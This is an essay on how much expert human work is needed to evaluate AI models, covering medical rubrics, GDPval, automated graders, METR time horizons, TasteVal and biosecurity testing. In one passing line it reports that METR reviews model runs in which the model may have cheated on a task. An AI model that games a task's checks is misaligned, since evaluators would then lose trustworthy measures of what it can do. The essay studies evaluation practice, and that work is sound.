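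Most of these errors did not show in the average scores. Across 18 models, the revision raised the mean score by only 0.027 and left the ranking largely unchanged. But the grader's verdict on the same replies changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it judged an unchanged criterion again. The physicians also found faults in the original criteria that had nothing to do with Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid advice. Another gave 7 points for stopping a medicine, while a third deducted 10 for the same thing.

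Criteria also go out of date. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 US editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that physicians consult for current recommendations. The editors had revised 283 topics in those nine months, and 140 of the revisions substantively changed the clinical advice. Not every such change would affect a HealthBench criterion, but a criterion that was correct when written can become wrong as clinical advice changes.

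A model can lose marks for being up to date if the grading standard is outdated. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), every model trained on newer clinical guidance scored below the original on a set of lung-cancer questions whose answer key followed older guidance. Without a specialist who knew that the guidance had changed, a tester might have concluded that the training had failed.

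### Reusing the criteria on Google's AI Overviews

People without medical training can still run a large test by using criteria that physicians have already written. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and collected 3,474 usable AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. GPT-4.1 then graded these against 41,180 of the physicians' criteria.

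The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), and they lost most of the accuracy points for omissions, not false statements. On emergency questions, 94.9% referred the user to care with suitable urgency. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

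This saved physicians a lot of time. For the Japanese adaptation, Hisada and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for a physician to review the criteria for one case and grade one reply. At that rate, having one physician grade each overview would have taken about 870 hours, and writing new criteria would have taken far longer.

Specific criteria also made the automated grader more useful. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of 861 overviews on a general criterion that the reply contain no factual errors. Among the passing overviews for which physicians had also named a particular claim to avoid, it found such a claim in 28%. Some of these verdicts may be grader mistakes or disputes about the criterion, but the results suggest that GPT-4.1 misses many errors unless a physician has described them beforehand.

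An overview may lose no points for a mistake the physicians did not foresee. If an overview conflicts with a criterion because one of them is out of date, the score does not show which. The physicians also wrote their criteria with longer chatbot replies in mind, so the overviews may have scored low on completeness partly because they were short, averaging 283 words.

### Renewing the standard with less expert work

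Models can take over much of the drafting when criteria need revision. In the Japanese project, GPT-5.5 searched for local guidelines and proposed new wording. Specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. They mostly used their own judgement to change weights, split criteria and delete unsuitable ones. Reviewers later caught five criteria that looked Japanese but still rested on foreign assumptions, such as one that named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist in Japan.

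The whole process took about one physician-hour per case. Writing a case for ClinConsensus took 8 to 16 hours and reviewing it took another 2 to 4, though those cases had more than twice as many criteria.

Bergamaschi and colleagues had models generate 4,561 test cases, with reference answers, from *BMJ Best Practice*. Their automated grader rated replies on a four-point scale and gave the same rating as physicians in 178 of 200 cases. This agreement may be inflated, because they had adjusted the grader's instructions on the same 200 cases. Still, the method strongly supports the view that few experts are needed to test AI, because editors already update the reference work for clinicians. But it still depends on the profession, because experts write the recommendations and rely on expert opinion where evidence is thin.

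A standard based on consensus is harder to interpret once physicians consult AI themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical questions. If physicians adopt a model's advice and then grade that model, agreement will rise whether or not the advice is good. This could happen even if physicians lose none of their skill.

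Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write treatment plans for 200 cases and then showed them an AI recommendation. The physicians left only 16% of their plans unchanged. The influence was mostly good in this study, as the share of plans that followed the reference recommendations rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The researchers could measure the effect because they had recorded each physician's own plan first. Testers who want independent grades can also record physicians' judgments before showing them AI output, but they cannot remove what a physician has already absorbed from AI in earlier practice.

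## Professionals grading work samples, and the models trained to replace them

Much professional work outside medicine also has no single right answer. Two accountants can build different spreadsheets from the same records, and both may satisfy the client. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) measures how well AI does such work by having professionals compare AI output with work by people in the same occupation. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and property brokers.

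The people who supplied the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. They based each request on their own jobs, usually attached reference files, and supplied the finished work. An average of five reviewers then checked each task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

A model receives the same request and files. Another professional in the same occupation then compares the unlabelled human and AI versions and picks the better one or declares a tie. Graders may sometimes have guessed which was which, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's output occasionally included its name. In the 2025 results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

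### The cost in expert hours

The tasks and the human versions can be reused once experts have produced them, but an expert has to make each new comparison. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was seeing the task for the first time.

For its published results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and model. Testing ten models on the 220 public tasks this way would take 10 × 220 × 9 = 19,800 comparisons. At one hour each, they would take 19,800 hours, or 11 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. At 109 minutes each, they would take about 36,000 hours, or 20 years. The lower estimate is probably more accurate if the same people grade a task repeatedly, since they need to study the files only once. Using one attempt and one grader would reduce the total to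 2,200 comparisons, but each verdict would depend on one person's opinion.

Those opinions often differ. GDPval scores a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged over many pieces of work. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time by this measure, while two people tossing coins would reach 50%. OpenAI also had other experts re-examine pieces on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, and about 23% of their ratings favored the model's version. A model's overall win rate is more reliable than any one verdict because many of these differences cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

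OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Counting only agreement above the 50% expected by chance, that is about three quarters of the agreement experts had with each other. The grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because it had no internet access and others because it could run only one programming language. It also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI still recommends expert grading and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

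### How to build a grader from expert judgement

Developers can do more than ask a model which piece of work is better. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a longer procedure, which they developed at Forum AI:

1. Senior practitioners look at AI outputs in interviews and explain how they judge them. These interviews took several hundred hours across several fields.
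2. A small team turns the reasons that keep recurring into written standards, and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently.
3. A largely separate group of experts labels a set of outputs independently, and a senior expert settles the disagreements. The results are the gold labels.
4. Engineers adjust the automated grader until it reproduces some of the gold labels. They may not change the standards at this stage, because they could then raise agreement by bending the standards to suit the grader.
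5. They test the grader on gold labels that they had set aside.

Goldfarb and colleagues measured how well experts agreed when judging AI answers about news and politics. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the researchers wanted at least 0.67. Two experts reached 0.83 when sorting cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and 0.72 when deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. The experts reached only 0.65 when deciding whether a slanted answer leaned left or right.

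The automated grader matched the settled labels well. Its F1 score, a measure closely related to the macro-F1 used for HealthBench, was 0.81 for source type, 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean. The test sets were small, with roughly 100 to 160 items each. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might have settled the disputed cases differently.

They then tested whether a capable model could build a grader without the experts' guidance. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, received a short description of the task and some examples, built their own graders for source quality, and revised them once. The expert-guided grader, which also used Claude Code, identified bad sources with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the experts, Codex's grader scored 0.30 and Claude Code's scored 0.03.

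The experiment by Goldfarb and colleagues is too limited to establish their conclusion that prompting cannot replace expert reasoning. The agents had one round of revision and never saw the experts' standards, which count commercial, informal and state-controlled sources as bad. An agent could judge sources sensibly by some other definition and still score poorly. An agent given the written standards might do nearly as well. In that case the grader would need those standards but might need few of the experts' labels.

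### Why narrow criteria produce more agreement

The highest agreement so far comes from a benchmark that splits each piece of work into many small checks. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 professional tasks built at Google DeepMind around drawings, scans, maps and charts. A specialist spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving it and writing the rubric. The rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, an average of 71 per task.

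The automated grader, called the Agentic Autorater, is an AI agent that can open the finished files, look at the pages and run code to inspect features such as spreadsheet formulas. It marks each criterion as passed or failed and gives a reason. It isn't given the task's input files, because each criterion already specifies the value or feature to look for. It runs on an OpenAI model so that it will not favour Google's models.

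To test the Autorater, three experts separately graded one piece of work from each of 50 tasks. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of the criteria, and the Autorater agreed with them on 96.2%. Both the experts and the Autorater passed about 70% of the criteria, counted by weight, so chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement on minor formatting points could differ.

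In GDPval, by contrast, a grader has to decide how much a wrong figure matters compared with a clumsy layout. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two graders could notice the same strengths and faults and still prefer different versions. In MKA, the rubric writer has already settled this by weighting each criterion from 1 to 5. The grader only has to check, for example, whether a total falls within the stated tolerance.

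Graders can still disagree about a narrow criterion if it calls for judgement. HealthBench's physicians also graded one criterion at a time, yet they disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared four models with human graders and found that agreement was highest on the simplest questions and lower on the most complex ones. A more precise rubric helped all four models, but a gap remained, which suggests that the human graders were using knowledge that the rubric left out.

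Narrow criteria also move some of the disagreement to the writing of the rubric, where the scores don't show it. MKA's 99.8% means that three experts read one author's rubric in the same way, but they might have written quite different rubrics themselves. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. The researchers took 615 questions from business-school cases and had a model turn the instructors' written solutions into checklists. For a subset, trained annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before seeing the automated rubrics, which tests the choice of criteria as well as the grading.

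As with HealthBench, a rubric can also miss errors its author did not foresee, but a professional who compares two whole reports can mark one down for such errors.

Testers can now also grade GDPval's public tasks with expert-written rubrics that OpenAI has released. Singh, Yogin and colleagues used them with the Autorater, and Gemini 4 Carbon met about 88% of the weighted criteria. This took no new expert hours, but the score only measures the share of listed requirements that the work meets, so a client can't use it to judge whether a professional would have done better. The score also can't go above 100%, and 88% is already fairly close. Comparisons with human work have no fixed ceiling, because testers can replace the human version with a stronger one.

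### How many expert labels a grader needs

Automated graders vary too much for one good result to show that they are reliable in general. RAND, a policy research organisation, measured average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points in its own graders. The best one did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that a grader's biases can depend on the field, the type of response and the scoring method.

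Once testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Suppose a model truly meets a share *p* of the criteria. The Autorater wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that most experts passed, and wrongly passed 7.1% of those that most experts failed. The share it reports, *q*, is then

q = 0.979p + 0.071(1 − p), which gives p = (q − 0.071) / 0.908.

A reported score of 70% corresponds to a true score of 69.3%. The 7.1% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 11.4%. But across that range, the corrected score only varies from about 68% to 70%. So 50 expert-graded tasks were enough to correct scores fairly precisely on any number of other tasks, provided the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test that uses a small set of expert labels to decide how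 far to trust a much larger set of machine grades. This strongly supports the view that few experts are needed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the condition about equal error rates may not hold when testers compare models. A stronger model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the Autorater passed 30% of such a model's faulty work instead of 7.1%, a reported 70% would correspond to a true score of about 59%. The tester would not notice this unless experts had graded some of that model's work.

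More machine grading cannot fill this gap. If a grader tends to choose longer answers, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that a grader's comparisons alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. In tests on 48 sets of real comparisons, using up to 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. A few trusted labels for each grader and task can show which explanation is right. The bias towards length was strong in cheap graders and absent in the most advanced ones, so a correction worked out for an old grader may be wrong for a new one.

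Machine grading saves fewer expert labels when the model under test is as good as its grader. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model, methods that combine many machine grades with some correct labels can cut the number of labels needed by at most half. A tester who would need 1,000 expert labels without the grader would still need at least 500 with it. The savings they found in practice were even smaller.

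This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. It probably does not apply in MKA, because a specialist has already given the Autorater the expected answers. The Autorater was right about 96% of the criteria, while the best model it tested, Claude Fable 5.2, met about 73%. A grader can therefore outperform the model it grades if experts have solved the task beforehand, but it loses that advantage on work that no expert has solved.

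Testers who are short of experts may be tempted to validate one model with another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 programming examples in the test set. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is between two models. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only the agreement figure could easily mistake it for agreement with people.

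### When tasks, standards or models change

GDPval's comparisons require a full round of expert grading for every new model, while MKA's rubrics require only spot checks of whether the Autorater still makes the same mistakes.

New tasks need new rubrics. At three to eight hours per task, a second set the size of MKA would take 600 to 1,600 hours, plus the specialists' review time. That is far less than the 19,800 hours for ten models in GDPval. Models may be able to do some of the writing. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for financial research under expert guidance. Answers graded with its rubrics received scores similar to those from the experts' own rubrics. Its scores were closer to the experts' than any other tested system's on two of three benchmarks. On the third, another system was closer by a margin small enough to be chance.

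Moving to a new field takes more work. Goldfarb and colleagues write that the standards and the network of experts must be rebuilt each time, even if the software can be reused. They also plan to keep about 65% of their test questions fixed and replace the rest as the news changes. If the standards change, gold labels made under the old ones become outdated, and experts have to revisit at least the cases the change affects.

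A grader trained on older models' work may also do worse on newer models' work. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as graders to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from weak models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. Every grader was less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy on the weaker models' answers. Nearly all the graders also did worse on problems they had not seen in training.

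These graders were small, and a large model working from a detailed rubric may hold up better. Retraining was also unusually easy in this experiment because the problems had known answers, so a computer could label the new training examples. For a legal memo or a building plan, experts would have to supply the new labels. They might also find the work of stronger models harder to label, since the experts in GDPval agreed with each other less when judging it.

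### What experts find hard about the work

With automated graders, experts grade less and write standards more, which many of them have never done. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study in 2025 of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were consultants and academics who specialise in teaching. The study covered only one small project, but it shows problems that agreement figures leave out.

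The three developers first drafted the grading criteria themselves from online advice, and found them too generic. One guessed that an automated grader would deserve six out of ten with these criteria and perhaps nine with expert help. The developers then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts were supposed to judge the criteria, but they kept slipping into judging the chatbot. One expert said it took a while to work out what they were evaluating. Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them with experience at work.

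Grading was no easier, because an expert had to read all of each conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This was so tedious that the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them roughly how the experts would judge. They also used an automated grader, but its scores could shift when they added to its instructions. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, they considered dropping it as unimportant. Dropping such criteria helps to tell two models apart, but it could also remove a very important requirement that both models happen to meet.

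The experts also tired of supplying example conversations. One expert could manage only two or three at a time before the questions began to repeat, and worried about giving away the "tips and tricks" of the job. Several still found the project worthwhile, partly because they trusted their own university to use their knowledge well. One expert's main wish for the workshops was to reword a criterion and see at once how the automated grader's scores changed, but the team had no tool for this.

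## Human working time as the measure of AI ability

GDPval's graders judge whether a model's work is as good as a professional's. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are a measure of the task's difficulty, not of how long the model can work alone. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

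### From working times to a horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These specialists average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program checks each attempt, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, and a fourth gives up after eight. Only the three successes count, and the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is 4, so this is a four-hour task. Their ordinary average would be 4 hours 40 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person.

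The model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. These are invented results for a model that made 20 attempts at tasks of each length:

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 14 | 70% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 30% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 5% |

METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is

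log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is zero when *p* is 50%. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. With *t* in hours, the best fit to the invented results has α and β both at about 0.94. The curve crosses 50% at two hours, where log₂ t = α/β = 1. It crosses 80% at about 43 minutes, so someone who needs a higher success rate can rely on this model only for much shorter tasks.

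A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, even those near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The experts' task times are already recorded, but for each new model, people still have to review runs in which it may have cheated. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory finish in a day, but with repairs and reviews the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

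### How fast horizons are growing

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, though METR gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the task set was nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

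METR therefore needed longer tasks, and it published results from a new set on November 20, 2026. The update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the time horizon is still growing exponentially and now doubles about every four months. The long-run trend had been a doubling every six or seven months. At four months per doubling, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months.

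### Estimated times for the longest tasks

The apparent speed-up depends on the longest tasks, which have the least human data. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined the 228 tasks METR was using before the November update. Typically, about four people had attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, there was no usable measured time, often because too few people had succeeded. An expert's estimate was used instead.

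These gaps are more common among long tasks. Nine months after the original paper, one of the method's designers at METR wrote that most of the longer tasks had no human baseline. Cotra, who also works at METR, said the times for long tasks were more often "guesstimated" than those for short ones.

An error in estimating how long the longest tasks take people affects the scores of the newest models far more than those of older ones. If the 16-hour tasks really take 32 hours, the invented model's horizon rises only from 2 hours to about 2.1, because it fails nearly all those tasks anyway. But the horizon of a stronger model, one that succeeds on 100%, 95%, 80% and 50% of attempts at the four task lengths, rises from about 15 hours to more than 28.

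Another weakness is that METR leaves out failed attempts, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But someone who gives up after eight hours might have needed longer than that to finish. In the four-hour example, counting the fourth person as finishing in exactly eight hours would raise the estimate to about 4 hours 45 minutes, and the true figure could be higher.

ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting the failures raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become roughly 15 to 18 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a doubling time of four months would change by less than two weeks. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR thought, every model's horizon rises by 40%, and the doubling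 time stays the same.

People differ a lot in speed, which could cause larger errors. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired. A stated horizon of 12 hours therefore means 12 hours for a particular group of contractors who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

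An error that grows with task length could change the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they'd be for an average specialist, and METR would understate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and has asked METR for it. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised a related worry that wrong estimates for long tasks could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. The designer replies that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error of this kind would hardly affect the long-run doubling time. That argument is good for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the last year or two, when most of the progress came on tasks of several hours or more.

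Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

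### What longer baselines cost

Human baselines become more expensive as models improve, because only longer tasks can still distinguish between the best models. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is over $310 an hour, which is high for wages alone, but the total would also cover recruitment, checking and failed attempts. If only half the attempts succeeded and each failed attempt also lasted the full 32 hours, two successful baselines per task would take 6,400 hours.

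Twenty-five specialists working full time could do the 3,200 hours in a little over three weeks. Few people with this experience are free for that long, so the work is likely to take months, and the leading models' horizon may double before it is done.

More ambitious measurements would need far more people. Someone who wants to hand over critical work may care about the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. The designer at METR estimates that measuring this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If the tasks were 32 hours long, two baselines for each would take 19,200 hours. Results for software tasks also don't necessarily carry over to other fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading and operating a computer screen.

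Testers can rank models without any human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a major alternative, combines many benchmarks into one score based on which models succeed on which questions. However, its scores are hard for outsiders to interpret, because a reader can picture a two-hour job but not a particular number of index points. This supports the view that few experts are needed to tell which model is better. Describing a model's ability in human terms still requires people who can do the work.

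### Finding people who will work without AI

A baseline has to come from experts working without AI because otherwise the measure would change as AI improved. If AI halved the time people needed for every task, each task would count as half as long, and every model's horizon would halve although no model had become worse. If people lost skill and became slower without AI, tasks would look longer and models would look better.

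In a different kind of study, METR has seen how hard it can be to get people to work without AI. In early 2025 it ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, choosing at random whether they could use AI on each piece of work, and found that AI slowed them down. It then ran a follow-up with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, explains why this method is now unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, and some kept particular pieces of work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up.

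So some participants were unwilling to risk doing certain work without AI, but this doesn't show that they could no longer do it. A developer who can still program well may not want to spend a day on something that AI could finish in an hour.

Developers who hold back some of their tasks distort the result, even if everyone else follows the rules. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those four tasks, the study will show no saving. METR concluded that AI had probably sped developers up more than its raw data suggested. It also found that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

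METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant worked on the same task, making a model-training script run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back the most suitable work, because METR had chosen the task. But the result only compares the two models. To measure how much either one adds to a person working alone, METR would still need a group without AI.

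Testers may be able to overcome some of this reluctance by offering more money. That would help recruit people who still have the skill, but there could be fewer of them if companies hire fewer beginners. The same constraint applies to tests in other fields, including those that compare models with biologists.

### Twenty-four researchers against the models

Asking for abstention only where it matters can make it easier. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing a language model's training text. They then recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

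A person or a model acts as the researcher and describes an experiment. The same AI coding agent writes every researcher's program, runs it and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The human researchers had the agent to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so this is a baseline only for unaided judgement.

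Even this limited ban is hard to enforce. A tester can watch people during a two-hour session or record their screens, but over several days with internet access, a participant could easily ask a chatbot for help on another device. TasteVal has AI monitors that read every proposed experiment, but they are there to keep the researcher and the coding agent to their separate roles, and a proposal drafted with AI may look the same as one drafted without it. Unless someone supervises the whole run, the tester has to rely partly on the participants' honesty. Cheating would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse by comparison.

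The score is based on computing time, not working time. If the best human attempt at a problem needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model reached it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it outperformed the experts. A run by the model cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly for salary at $119 an hour. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000, or $27,000 per problem.

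At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. This sets a higher standard than an average would, but with only two or three attempts it still depends a lot on who was available. A different group might have included someone much better. The confidence interval does not account for this, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the problems and the runs while keeping the best human attempt fixed.

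The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Measured by computing time, the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing they took. By that measure, the models' performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that an expert could also reach.

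The strongest human researchers were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. They first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The problems may also have suited the models, since each came with a fast and accurate way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. No human attempted that version, so nobody knows whether the experts would also have done worse.

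The study used the same recorded human runs to evaluate all 20 models, so a small amount of expert work was enough to measure many models. The runs become less useful once models outperform the experts. If a model beats the best expert, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that expert's final result, and any further improvement doesn't count. The benchmark therefore compares the newest models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and converts the result into human units. If Opus 5.0 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model would score 2.4.

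This is a reasonable way to continue when no available expert can keep up. Testers could keep adding links to the chain without hiring anyone. But the estimates of human working time would then rest on comparisons made years earlier, and an error in one link would carry over to every later model. The chain also measures only the kind of problem that the original experts attempted, so a new kind of research would need a new group of people.

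### Can models design the tests?

Designing a test takes expert time as well. TasteVal problems took an average of about 30 hours each to design and build. Testers would need fewer specialists if models could do this work. In its November 2026 update, METR tested whether models can by asking them to design new evaluations, which its own researchers then scored.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR called newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both statements could be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, which a design could meet without being useful to METR. The article doesn't explain where METR set the bar. It supports the claim that models have improved at designing evaluations, but not that they can already replace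 the people who do it.

This result depends on the judgement of METR's staff, because there is no answer key for a good evaluation. They know what makes a test informative, but they may favour the kinds of test they would have written themselves. Scores from a second organisation would show how much of the result is specific to METR.

Models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR had already tested this kind of judgement in September, when its pre-release examination of Opus 5.5 included rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks (METR, 2026). One likely reason models do worse is that developers train them by rewarding success, which is harder when no program can check the answer. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

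## Biologists who test models for dangerous knowledge

Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They can't just search its replies for forbidden topics, because medicine and basic research use much of the same knowledge. A reply can also be long and sound confident but contain an error that would ruin the experiment. A layperson can't tell such a reply from one that would work, and so may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

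Non-specialists are often sure of wrong answers about biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants who had AI help and said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. Biologists have a milder form of the problem outside their own subfield. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report that accompanied the model, says that several expert testers found the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One warned that they might have missed its errors there.

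Specialists write test questions, supply human baselines and red-team models in open-ended conversation. They also design and grade uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task, on paper or in a laboratory, with AI than without it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 questions. The questions concern practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs the test, keeps overtly hazardous material out of it.

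Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so the virologists' average of 22% is well above what guessing would produce. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and colleagues.

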